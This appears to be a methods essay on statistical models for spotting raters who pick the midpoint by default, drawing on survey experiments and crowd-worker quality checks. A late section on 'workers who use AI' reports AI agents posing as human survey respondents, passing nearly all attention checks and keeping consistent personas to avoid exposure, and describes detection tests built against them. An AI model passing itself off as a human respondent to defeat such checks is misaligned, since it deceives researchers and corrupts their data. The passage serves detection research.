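Undecided people may also lean toward the middle without all choosing the same option. *Mixture Models for Ordinal Responses with a Flexible Uncertainty Component*, by Tutz and Schneider (2017), replaces the even spread with a beta-binomial distribution centred on the midpoint. Answers spread evenly when its parameter α is 1, gather in the middle when α is above 1, and gather at the ends when α is below 1. Tutz and Schneider simulated 2,000 answers on a seven-point scale, with 500 datasets for each setting. When undecided people strongly favoured the middle, a model that assumed an even spread could estimate almost no uncertainty. It also estimated the effects of predictors less accurately.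 When half of the answers were undecided and α was 4, its mean squared error was about twice that of the correct model for one effect and about four times for a larger effect.

Tutz and Schneider's version is more realistic than an even spread, but it makes undecided answers harder to recognise. With α at 4 on a five-point scale, undecided raters would give shares of 10.6%, 24.2%, 30.3%, 24.2% and 10.6%. Each is within a percentage point of the share that honest Beta(2, 2) opinions would give. An analyst could not tell the two apart with any realistic number of ratings of average outputs, so they need predictors, such as output quality, that change opinions but not how undecided raters answer. *A Rating Scale Mixture Model* (Colombi, Giordano and Tutz, 2021) similarly separates answers driven by content from a tendency to choose the middle or the extremes whatever the question.

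### Raters who use the scale differently

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, usually explain middle scores without any defaulting. Their rater models describe how each person uses the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the many-facet Rasch model, which compares the probabilities of neighbouring scores:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (such as coherence), and ρ is the rater's severity. τₖ is the rater's own threshold for giving score k and not k − 1. Raising ρ by 1 divides the odds of each score against the one below it by 2.7.

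Suppose one rater gave all 1,000 invented ratings, to outputs of equal quality. Setting the other terms to zero, the thresholds are minus the logarithms of the ratios between neighbouring counts. The ratio of 2s to 1s is 186/78, so the first threshold is −0.87, and the ratio of 3s to 2s is 472/186, so the next is −0.93. The table compares these with two raters who never default:

| Rater | Thresholds for scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Standard deviation |
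|---|---|---|
| Honest opinions, Beta(2, 2) | −0.87, −0.18, 0.18, 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, with 25% default 3s | −0.87, −0.93, 0.93, 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Avoids the ends, Beta(5, 5) | −2.54, −0.64, 0.64, 2.54 | 1.85 |

The Rasch model fits all three perfectly without counting any answers as defaults. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, with a higher value meaning more centrality. They also associate avoiding the ends with closely spaced thresholds, which conflicts with this index, but the calculation above supports the index. Default 3s raise the index too, so on its own it can't distinguish a rater who defaults from one who judges everything and keeps to the middle. The individual thresholds are more informative, because defaults move the inner pair, while avoiding the ends moves the outer pair furthest. But they can't distinguish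 defaults from the softened scores in the first section, because both produce the same histogram.

The graded response model works with the probability of reaching a score or going above it:

P(Y ≥ k) = g(a × (θ − bₖ))

where g is the inverse of the logit, bₖ is a threshold and a is the rater's sharpness. A rater with a = 0.5 reacts to a difference in quality as a rater with a = 1 reacts to half that difference. This is another way to represent compression, because a rater with low sharpness gives similar scores to good and bad outputs. With a = 1, the thresholds that match the invented histogram are ±1.03 and ±2.47, compared with ±0.61 and ±2.15 for the honest opinions. The model has absorbed the extra 3s by widening the middle band from 1.2 to 2.1, as ordered probit does.

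### The 2026 study of human raters

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings is the closest published example of these methods on human ratings of AI outputs. Fifteen raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. On the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because so many scores were 7s. On accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

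Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also had widely spread thresholds for many of the 19 systems, which the paper interprets as a preference for the middle of the scale. That could be right, but the paper's model had no term for default answers, so it couldn't have detected them.

The evidence that rater habits caused the change in rankings is also weaker than it first appears. One model trained on human feedback had already moved from third to second among the machine systems in an intermediate analysis that treated the scores as ordered but included no rater terms. The rest of the change appeared only once the analysis included severity and thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate statistical model for each system, because the data couldn't identify a single model covering all the systems. The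 separate models might not share a zero point, so comparing quality estimates between them is risky. Many of the rater estimates also rested on few ratings.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* proposes a many-facet Rasch model in which all AI graders share one set of thresholds. This allows for differences between graders in harshness, but not in centrality, the tendency to choose middle scores.

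Rater models can include default answers. *Investigating the functioning of a middle category* fitted a mixture of Rasch-type models to a personality questionnaire whose middle option was a question mark. For most of the questionnaire's scales, the model fitted better with two groups of people. The larger group almost never chose the question mark, while the smaller group chose it much more often. This supports the idea that some people use the middle option habitually, although a question mark is a more obvious way to answer "I don't know" than a 3 out of 5 is.

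### Evidence that would separate the models

The models agree about the average outputs but not about excellent ones. Suppose the raters also score outputs so good that anyone who judges them gives a 5, and suppose their habits don't change. The models fitted to the invented histogram then predict the following scores, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | Unjudged or displaced ratings of average outputs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
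|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete beta with spike | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Middle-inflated ordered probit, equal bands | 21% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 79% |
| Generalised model, opinions evenly spread | 27% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| CUB with refuge at 3 | 42% | 4% | 4% | 26% | 4% | 62% |
| Ordered logit with the most random answers | 39% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 69% |
| Many-facet Rasch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 88% |

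The Rasch row uses outputs three units of θ better than average, because this model never makes a 5 certain. As quality rises, each score becomes more likely relative to the one below it, so 3s almost vanish. If 3s disappeared steadily as quality rose, that would therefore favour a rater model, especially if each rater's thresholds stayed the same across tasks.

If some excellent outputs still get 3s, that would be evidence for one of the models with a spike. If a few also get 1s and 2s, some raters are probably clicking at random, and CUB with a refuge would fit the ratings better than a spike alone. An analyst could look for evidence for the generalised model by comparing excellent outputs with terrible ones. If 30% of the terrible outputs got a 3 but only 10% of the excellent ones did, raters would seem to be avoiding harsh scores, and a single default rate would be wrong for both batches.

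Excellent outputs would do less to distinguish the discrete beta model from the middle-inflated ordered probit, because their predictions, 25% and 21%, are close. Both models assume some raters choose 3 without judging, and they differ only in the curve they use for everyone else. A test of attention or knowledge, such as a quiz on the text just scored, would support both equally if raters who failed it gave more 3s whatever the text's quality. The choice between the models depends on whether raters space the points on the scale evenly. If they don't, the ordered probit's free cut points are worth the extra data they need.

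## What people mean when they choose the middle

The scores alone can't show whether a spike at the middle option comes from people who weren't judging. Survey researchers have collected the most evidence from outside the scores, largely by asking people afterwards why they chose the middle.

### Asking people why they said "neither"

*Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2012) used face-to-face interviews conducted in April and May 2008 with 3,113 people in Britain. The polling company Ipsos MORI had matched the sample to the population. Each person was asked one of three questions, chosen at random: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh the dangers. A printed card showed five options, with "neither/nor" in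 the middle. It did not show "don't know", but interviewers recorded that answer if people volunteered it.

Anyone who chose "neither/nor" then got a follow-up question. They could say that they didn't really have an opinion, that they had an opinion "right in the middle", or that neither description fitted. People who said neither fitted explained why in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

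| Question | "Neither/nor" answers | No opinion | Opinion in the middle | Unclear | No opinion, as a share of all answers on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 312 | 79% | 18% | 3% | 33% |
| Nanotechnology | 125 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 15% |
| GM foods | 289 | 69% | 26% | 5% | 23% |

(The paper's table of raw answers appears to swap the last two questions, so the counts here follow its appendix.)

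Most of the middle answers were therefore hidden "don't knows". The last column, which excludes people who openly said "don't know", comes closest to a directly observed default rate.

The follow-up also allows a rough check on inflated discrete beta regression. From most to least satisfied with the Commission, the counts were 11, 130, 312, 142 and 140. Fitting a beta curve with a spike in the middle gives a π of about 22%, compared with 33% from the follow-up. The curve implies that 26% of people with an opinion are in the middle, but only about 12% said they were. Fewer people with an opinion were in the middle than in the categories on either side of it. A curve with a single hump can't reproduce that dip, so the model counts about 80 people without an opinion as moderates.

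Sturgis and colleagues conclude that people who feel they ought to have an opinion choose the middle to save face. Laziness doesn't explain the hidden "don't knows" well, because they tended to report more interest in the subject than people who openly said "don't know". On the Commission question, 46% of the hidden group said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of the open group. Interest in science showed a similar gap for GM foods (36% against 24%) and a smaller one for nanotechnology that could be due to chance.

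They also repeated their analysis of satisfaction with the Commission after moving the hidden "don't knows" out of the middle. Men and people interested in politics were significantly more satisfied before the move, but neither difference was significant afterwards. This is limited evidence that the hidden "don't knows" had distorted the results. The coefficient for political interest barely changed (0.12 to 0.11), and lost significance because the number of answers fell from 735 to 479. The coefficient for men fell from 0.30 to 0.18, but with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.17, that drop could easily be noise. The effect on the share of neutral answers is much clearer, since 30% of the people asked about the Commission had looked neutral but only about 5% said they were.

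The follow-up may have overstated the problem. It listed having no opinion as the first option, and it had no option for "it depends" or for leaning slightly to one side. Sturgis and colleagues also deliberately chose subjects that few people think about, which they describe as "limiting cases".

Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019), in *Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales*, asked 9,056 members of a Swedish online panel about raising unemployment benefits and increasing the number of wolves. People gave their reasons in an empty text box, so that the survey didn't suggest any. On wolves, 41% chose the midpoint. Of these, 27% gave only reasons that fit a middle position, such as seeing both sides or wanting the number to stay the same. Another 61% gave only other reasons, most often that they didn't know enough. So about a quarter of all answers on wolves were midpoints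 chosen for reasons other than a middle opinion, even though there was no interviewer to impress.

In a smaller follow-up in 2019, the researchers asked people at every point of the scale to explain their choice. When there was no "don't know" option, 48% of people at the midpoint mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with at most 4% at any other point. The coding of these reasons was preliminary, but a gap this large supports putting the model's spike at the midpoint. It provides little evidence about people who click without reading, because they are unlikely to type an honest explanation.

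### What a "don't know" option changes

Offering "don't know" openly did little to reduce the number of hidden "don't knows" at the midpoint. Sturgis and colleagues tested this in October 2008 with 2,084 new people, half of whom saw the option on the card. On the Commission question, the option raised "don't know" from 24% to 31% but barely changed "neither/nor", which went from 25% to 24%. The extra "don't knows" seem to have come from people who would otherwise have picked a side. The follow-up still classed 74% of the "neither/nor" answers as having no opinion behind them, compared with 80% without the option. On GM foods, the option made almost no difference.

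It helped more in Sweden. When Lindgren and colleagues offered it on the wolf question, 16% of people took it, and the midpoint's share of the remaining answers fell from 41% to 33%. But 54% of the people who still chose the midpoint gave only reasons that didn't fit a middle position. By that measure, the default rate fell from about 25% to 18%. In *Middle response functioning in likert-responses to personality items*, Kulas, Stachowski and Haynes found that people used the middle option to mean "not applicable" even when the instructions implied they should skip anything they didn't know.

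How much offering a "don't know" option matters depends on the subject. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, without offering a midpoint. Including "don't know" changed the balance of opinion on only some of the issues, generally by one to three percentage points. It mainly affected answers on less prominent issues and among people who knew little about politics.

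### Slow middle answers and quick ones

Kulas and Stachowski, in *Middle category endorsement in odd-numbered Likert response scales*, found that people took relatively long to give middle answers to personality questions, whereas you would expect quick answers if they were saving effort. People often meant "it depends" by the middle option, and chose it more often when a question was unclear.

Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, found that how quickly people choose the midpoint depends on how often they use it. They timed the answers of 161 people, many of them students, and of 786 employees of German dealerships and sales branches. In both groups, someone who almost never used the midpoint took about 20% longer to choose it than to pick a side. Their estimates imply that someone who used it 30% of the time chose it about 11% faster than other options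 among the employees, but about 2% slower in the smaller group.

*Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* reports the same two patterns. It also reports that people took longer to answer when their own position was close to the statement's, which is when you would expect the choice to be hard.

A quick 3 therefore suggests a habit, while a slow one could come from a rater who judged the output average or from one who couldn't decide. Very fast answers are a limited proxy for defaults because they would miss undecided raters who took their time. Henninger and Plieninger also discarded each person's unusually fast and slow answers, so their results offer little evidence about instant clicks.

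### The case for taking the middle at face value

Other experiments suggest that most midpoint answers are valid. In *Neither agree nor disagree*, Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024) had 1,606 Americans answer the same personality questions twice, once with five options and once without the middle one. Without the midpoint, more than 90% of the people who had chosen it moved to mild agreement or mild disagreement. If they had answered at random, half would have chosen an extreme. The scales with a midpoint were also slightly more reliable, with an average coefficient of 0.84 compared with 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

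This is good evidence against random clicking, but not against hidden "don't knows", because someone with no opinion who has to choose a side will probably choose a mild answer too. Kankaraš and Capecchi had also removed people who rushed or failed several quality checks, and most people know more about their own personality than about nanotechnology. Kankaraš and Capecchi suspect that a minority used the midpoint to avoid answering, especially on questions about honesty and how they treat others.

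Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) asked people who chose the midpoint which way they leaned. Using those leanings didn't make the answers more valid, so they concluded that these people belonged at the midpoint. Sturgis and colleagues reply that this tests only for hidden leanings. It can't identify people who chose the midpoint because they had no opinion, since they don't lean either way.

The wording of the midpoint may explain part of the disagreement. In an analysis of six telephone surveys, Wang and Krosnick found that removing a middle option labelled "fair" or "about equally" made the data worse. Those labels describe a judgement, whereas "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" is also true of someone who has never thought about the matter.

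"Not sure" is even more ambiguous. Bradley, Peabody and colleagues (2015), in *Rating Scales in Survey Research*, analysed 1,595 students' answers to 13 statements about their readiness for university, with "not sure" as the middle option. The scale worked better when they treated "not sure" as a missing answer. The average readiness of students who chose it fell between that of students who disagreed and students who agreed, but this could also happen if students at every level of readiness chose it.

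A midpoint is probably an attentive and accurate answer most of the time when people know the subject and the label describes a real position. The British and Swedish results show that it usually isn't when people know little about the subject and the label could also mean having no opinion.

### Different reasons, one spike

All of these reasons can produce the same excess of 3s:

| What the rater means by a 3 | Read the output? | Reached a view? | Careless? |
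|---|---|---|---|
| "It is exactly average" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It depends: the facts are good but the writing is bad" | Yes | Yes, a mixed one | No |
| "I cannot tell" | Yes | No | No |
| "I do not care" | Perhaps | No | Not necessarily |
| "I did not read it" | No | No | Yes |

Only the last is carelessness by definition. The first two are not default answers, but they still add to π if there are more of them than the smooth curve predicts, as with the convinced centrists in the Belgian survey. For example, if a tenth of the outputs are the same stock reply, and every rater sincerely considers it average, the model can count all of those 3s as defaults.

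Carelessness is also only loosely related to choosing the middle. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, gave 743 online workers several questionnaires with attention checks and timed pages. On the three questionnaires with five-point scales, the correlations between signs of carelessness and a tendency to choose the midpoint were −0.02, 0.06 and 0.52. The 0.52 came from a list of negative emotions, which attentive workers rated 1.74 out of 5 on average. Honest answers were so far from the middle that even random clicking would produce more 3s.

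### From opinions to the quality of outputs

The percentages from attitude surveys shouldn't be applied to ratings of AI outputs. Sturgis and colleagues asked about subjects that many people had never considered, while a rater can see the output and reread it, so "no opinion" should be rarer. Product ratings weakly support this. MeasuringU, a consultancy, reports that only 8% of 2,925 answers to a question about recommending a product fell on the middle of 11 options, slightly less than random clicking would produce, though even a low share can include answers chosen by default.

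Raters can see the output but can't always judge it. A crowd worker can read a medical answer twice and still not know whether the dosage is right, much like a Swede who has no idea how many wolves the country needs. The motive of saving face may also carry over to raters, since a worker who worries that the client will reject their work has a reason to hide uncertainty. The survey experiments didn't test this.

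The bigger difference is that a rating can be wrong, whereas nobody can be mistaken about feeling neutral toward wolves. A summary that invents a fact deserves a low score for accuracy. If a careful rater misses the invention and gives the summary a 3, that score is a mistaken judgement rather than a default answer. Asking the rater "did you have an opinion?" would not expose the error. Comparing the score with an expert's would, but it wouldn't show whether the rater had misjudged the summary or never judged it.

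The midpoint's label matters for ratings too. Wang and Krosnick's results suggest that raters use a midpoint such as "Fair", the label in the *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* speech tests, to express real judgements. The *SOMOS* midpoint, "neither natural nor unnatural", has the same form as the "neither/nor" option that many British respondents chose when they meant "don't know", so a spike there is more likely to include raters who couldn't tell.

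## How crowd workers break the assumptions

Taverne and Lambert fitted their model to Belgian survey data in which each person had answered one question about themselves. Crowd workers rate dozens or hundreds of outputs for pay, so several assumptions that were reasonable for that survey become doubtful. The model assumes that ratings are independent and that everyone who doesn't judge picks the same score. It also holds the default rate constant unless a predictor changes it, and analysts usually assume that the raters are people.

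### One worker, many ratings

Suppose ten workers each rate 100 outputs of average quality, and honest opinions follow Beta(2, 2). The same number of 3s can come from two workers who never judge or from ten who sometimes don't:

| | Two workers always answer 3 | All ten default on a fifth of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3s from workers 1 and 2 | 100 each | about 44 each |
| 3s from workers 3 to 10 | about 30 each | about 44 each |
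| 3s in total | 437 | 437 |
| Default rate π | 20% | 20% |
| Judgements lost by removing workers 1 and 2 | 0 | 160 |

The pooled histogram is the same whether two workers always answer 3 or every worker sometimes defaults to it, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the researchers can remove the two workers and keep 800 honest ratings. In the second, removing people doesn't lower the default rate, so the researchers have to shorten the task, change the scale or correct the averages for π.

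The estimate of π is also less certain when each worker defaults on either every rating or none. Even if every default rating were marked, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 independent ratings, but 12.6 points if those ratings came from ten such workers, because there would be only ten independent observations of worker behavior. An analyst who ignores which worker gave each rating would report an interval a tenth as wide as it should be.

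The repair is to give each worker r a separate default rate:

ln(π_r / (1 − π_r)) = γ + u_r

where u_r is a personal offset, like the earlier ones for harsh and lenient raters, with standard deviation σ. With γ = −1.39 and σ = 1, a typical worker defaults on 20% of outputs, a worker one standard deviation above that on 40%, and a worker one below on 8%. The average over all workers is about 24%, so an analyst shouldn't report the typical worker's rate as the share of all ratings that are defaults.

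This formula suits workers whose default rates differ by degree. It works less well if two workers always default and eight never do, because no finite logit gives a rate of 100% or zero, and the estimate of σ would keep growing. A separate class of workers who always answer 3 describes that case better. The model also needs offsets for each worker's harshness and spread, or it will assign a high default rate to someone who judges every item but gives ratings near the middle.

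Estimating a rate for each worker takes many ratings per person. For average outputs, the expected numbers of 3s are:

| Ratings per worker | Worker who never defaults | Worker who defaults on 20% | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 8.9 | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 29.6 | 43.7 | 4.6 |

Some projects deliberately collect few ratings from each worker. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgements about how AI agents handle private information, limited each of its 599 annotators to six samples so that the pool would be diverse. On a five-point scale, six ratings would be enough to spot someone who always clicks 3, since an honest worker rating six average outputs would give them all a 3 less than once in a thousand times. But they would provide almost no evidence of whether someone clicks 3 by default on a fifth of outputs.

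Several workers also have to rate each output. Otherwise, a worker who gives many 3s may just have received middling outputs. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) used a more suitable design. In it, 321 people from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, each labeled 30 Reddit posts for signs of distress, with a target of eight ratings per post. The model had an offset for each rater and another for each post. Thirty ratings would still be too few to estimate each worker's default rate precisely, but 321 workers would give a fair idea of how much the rates vary.

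### Careless answers away from the midpoint

A spike at 3 catches only workers who take refuge there. Suppose a fifth of ratings are careless and the rest follow Beta(2, 2). The model's estimates depend on how the careless workers click:

| Careless ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Estimated φ | Estimated π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 24.8% | 29.6% | 24.8% | 10.4% | 0.20 | 0 |
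| 20%, always 3 | 8.3% | 19.8% | 43.7% | 19.8% | 8.3% | 0.20 | 20% |
| 20%, at random | 12.3% | 23.8% | 27.7% | 23.8% | 12.3% | 0.23 | 0.5% |

When careless workers click at random, φ rises slightly and the model estimates that almost no answers are defaults. The fit is nearly perfect, so the analyst couldn't detect the problem from the histogram. If the careless workers always answered 5 instead, the average score would rise from 3 to 3.4. The model would fit this mostly with a higher μ, as if the outputs were better, and π would be only a few percent.

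Some workers may settle on whichever answer is most common. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) workers to label Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, with eight workers per post. They accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, but a few prolific workers still labelled posts without reading them, either at random or by a fixed strategy. Clients are often reluctant to reject work, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of care.

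Rizoiu and colleagues then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the others, and flagged anyone below 25%. Replacing the flagged workers' labels raised average agreement from 0.746 to 0.87 in one bad batch and from 0.710 to 0.91 in another. The threshold is lenient, because a worker choosing among three labels at random would match the majority about a third of the time. For later batches, they admitted only workers with at least 50% agreement, which should exclude most random labellers.

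However, 77.9% of posts in the final dataset were "neither", so a worker who always chose "neither" would have passed both tests easily. "Neither" was also the uncommitted option between the two sides. The agreement score therefore detects several kinds of careless labelling but could miss the kind most like choosing 3 by default on a five-point scale. When most outputs are excellent, a worker on that scale who always gave the most common answer would choose 5 every time.

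### What attention checks catch

An attention check is a question with a known answer that researchers mix in with the real ones. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), a paper about differences between annotators, reports that a study with a scale from −3 to +3 included two control texts. In one, the speaker was clearly certain that something was true, and in the other, clearly certain that something was false. The researchers accepted only the two highest scores for the first text and the two lowest for the second, and excluded anyone who missed either. This check would expose raters who habitually choose the middle option.

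A worker who always chose the middle would fail both checks, and one who clicked at random would pass both about 8% of the time. But a worker who chose the middle by default on a random fifth of items and judged the rest correctly would pass both 64% of the time.

More checks help, though not all of them relate to default answers. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting crowdsourced data, gives an example in which workers rated how offensive tweets were in batches of 40 questions. Each batch included one question that told workers what to answer, two repeated questions, and two tweets that the researchers had already rated as clearly offensive or inoffensive. The researchers removed a batch if the worker failed two of these five checks, which eliminated 12% of the data.

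A worker who always answered 3 would pass both repeated questions, because their answers never change, but would normally fail the other three checks. If a worker defaulted on a fifth of questions and answered the rest perfectly, about 72% of their batches would be accepted, assuming a five-point scale and tweets like the average outputs above. So a dataset can pass these checks and still contain many default ratings.

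The answer that an attention check asks for also matters. One survey about COVID-19 headlines told people to select "3" on a rating question. On a five-point scale, people who choose the middle option by default, whom the middle spike is meant to count, would pass that check without reading it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used attention tests in a much larger project, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They created Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons of AI responses, made by annotators in five countries. Before the main work, every annotator completed ten training tasks. In this phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant. For example, a request for a science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise.

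Annotators who failed at least two tests had to leave. If the tests were among the ten tasks, each person saw about one on average, so many careless annotators could not have failed twice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also required each group of 500 annotators to pass 85% of its tests before it started the main work, and had auditors grade written explanations of people's choices. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple quality or performance checks. That number can't be converted into a rate of choosing the middle by default, because the annotators chose a favourite response and had no middle option.

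### Rates that change during the work

Community Alignment ran its attention tests during training, when annotators had reason to be careful. In the main phase, the project instead asked for written explanations of 28% of choices. A default rate estimated from a training round may therefore be too low for later work. Rizoiu and colleagues saw quality drop between stages. The settings that gave the best agreement in testing, 0.798, gave much lower agreement in the first two production batches.

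A rate that rises during a session can also create a difference between identical systems. Suppose two systems both deserve an average of 4.0, workers see all of system A's outputs first, and the default rate rises from 10% to 30% between the halves. The observed averages are

0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9

0.7 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7

A single π for the whole session would be 20%, which is right on average but corrects both systems by the same amount and leaves system B behind. Showing outputs in random order removes the bias from the comparison. The analyst can also add time to the worker's equation:

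ln(π_rt / (1 − π_rt)) = γ + u_r + δt

If t is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, a δ of 1.35 raises a worker's rate of choosing the middle option by default from 10% to 30%. Higher pay or a warning about checks could also change this rate, so an analyst who pools batches with different conditions should include those conditions as predictors.

A straight line in t describes gradual tiredness, but some workers may read carefully for an hour and then stop reading. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* proposes finding that point by measuring how poorly a model reconstructs each of a person's answers and looking for a sudden change. The paper tests this method on one real dataset and several simulated ones. The method is easier to apply to questionnaires, where related questions make answers predictable, than to unrelated AI outputs.

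### Workers who use AI

Attention checks rely on the assumption that a rater who follows instructions is a person paying attention. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks, according to the abstract reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). It also kept a consistent persona and remembered its earlier answers, so checks for contradictions wouldn't reliably expose it.

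That experiment showed what an agent could do but didn't measure how many were at work. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others had mixed up people who use a language model for help, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that operate unaided on a platform for long periods. Platforms track accounts and devices over time, so passing one survey doesn't show that an agent could keep an account. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between the three cases is sound.

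Van der Stigchel and colleagues had earlier suggested that one of their Prolific datasets contained bots, based on response times and patterns across trials. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that this evidence was not enough to establish that bots were present, but they also show that bots can complete three common types of experiment.

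The best current estimates come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to samples of 76 to 205 respondents on seven platforms. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did. These included unusual typing, responses to hidden instructions that only an AI would read, and questions that tempt an AI to reveal more knowledge than a person would have. The shares failing at least one of the five included:

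| Source | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many rating datasets come from it. People who pasted text or looked up answers could also fail, so the 41% is not an estimate of how many workers were agents.

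*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, found automated software in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models, and differences in quality among human respondents mattered several times more than automation. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood said outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't released the tool. Still, both studies found much higher rates on MTurk than on the other platforms, and their MTurk figures probably differ in large part because they counted different things.

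People who misrepresent themselves are an older problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Litman's finding that some apparent bots were people abroad who knew little or no English and filled in surveys for money. Even a diligent worker with so little English can't judge an English summary, so their 3s could be defaults.

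More workers use a language model for help than have it do the whole job, at least when they have to write. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. They cite another study in which up to 24% used a language model after being asked not to. Those figures shouldn't be applied to plain ratings, because clicking a 3 is quicker than pasting an output into a chatbot. If workers also have to justify their scores, doing the task themselves could stop being quicker. Zhang, Milli and colleagues removed annotators they suspected of using AI to write explanations.

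AI-made ratings may not look like default answers. Rilla and colleagues report that language models' answers often vary less than people's. If a fifth of ratings came from AI agents whose scores followed the narrow Beta(5, 5) curve, and the rest came from people whose scores followed Beta(2, 2), the model would estimate a π of about 2% and a φ of 0.18. The analyst would slightly overestimate how much people agree and see little sign of the agents.

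Respondents who fail the tests can also shift averages. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. MTurk respondents gave significantly higher ratings than people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed.

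### Scoring a worker's whole record

Analysts can also compare all of a worker's ratings with those of other workers, without adding any checks. The oldest well-known approach, the Dawid–Skene model, estimates a table for each worker, with a row for each true score showing how often the worker gives each possible score. If someone always answers 3, all the rows are the same. On a five-point scale the table has 20 free probabilities, far too many to estimate from six or even 30 ratings without strong prior assumptions.

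A spammer score condenses the table into one number, usually from the squared differences between its rows. It is zero if the worker's answers don't depend on the true score, whether they always click 3, always click 5 or choose at random. Defaulting on a fifth of outputs shrinks the differences to 80% of what they would be if the worker judged every output, which lowers the spammer score to 64%. Random clicking on a fifth of outputs has the same effect, so the score can be used to identify a worker who isn't judging, but not which options they choose when they answer carelessly.

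MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, keeps that information. For worker r and an item whose true label is t,

P(answer t) = θ_r + (1 − θ_r) × ξ_r(t)

P(answer k) = (1 − θ_r) × ξ_r(k) for every other label k

Here θ_r is the share of items that the worker labels competently, and ξ_r is the worker's own distribution of answers on the rest. One worker's ξ can put all its probability on 3 and another's on 5, so MACE doesn't assume that workers share a default rate or a default option. But it makes no allowance for near misses. If honest raters give the consensus score only 60% of the time and otherwise choose a neighbouring one, MACE will put θ below 0.6 and treat more than 40% of their ratings as guesses. Inflated discrete beta regression allows for graded disagreement, so it is the better starting point for quality ratings, provided it is extended to include worker-level default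 rates and more than one possible default option.

Methods based on agreement also penalise workers for ambiguous items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 165 crowd workers and 13 language models do the same. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less than the models did, which may reflect carelessness. But the workers also disagreed more on texts that divided the researchers, so some of the disagreement came from the texts. A worker who pasted each text into a good model might get a better agreement score than one who read it carefully.

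The mixture models that classify each person as careful or careless would work well for the two workers who always answer 3, but not for ten who each default on a fifth of outputs, because none of the ten is always careful or always careless. The model that Ulitzsch and colleagues fitted to the PISA answers avoids this problem by classifying each answer separately.

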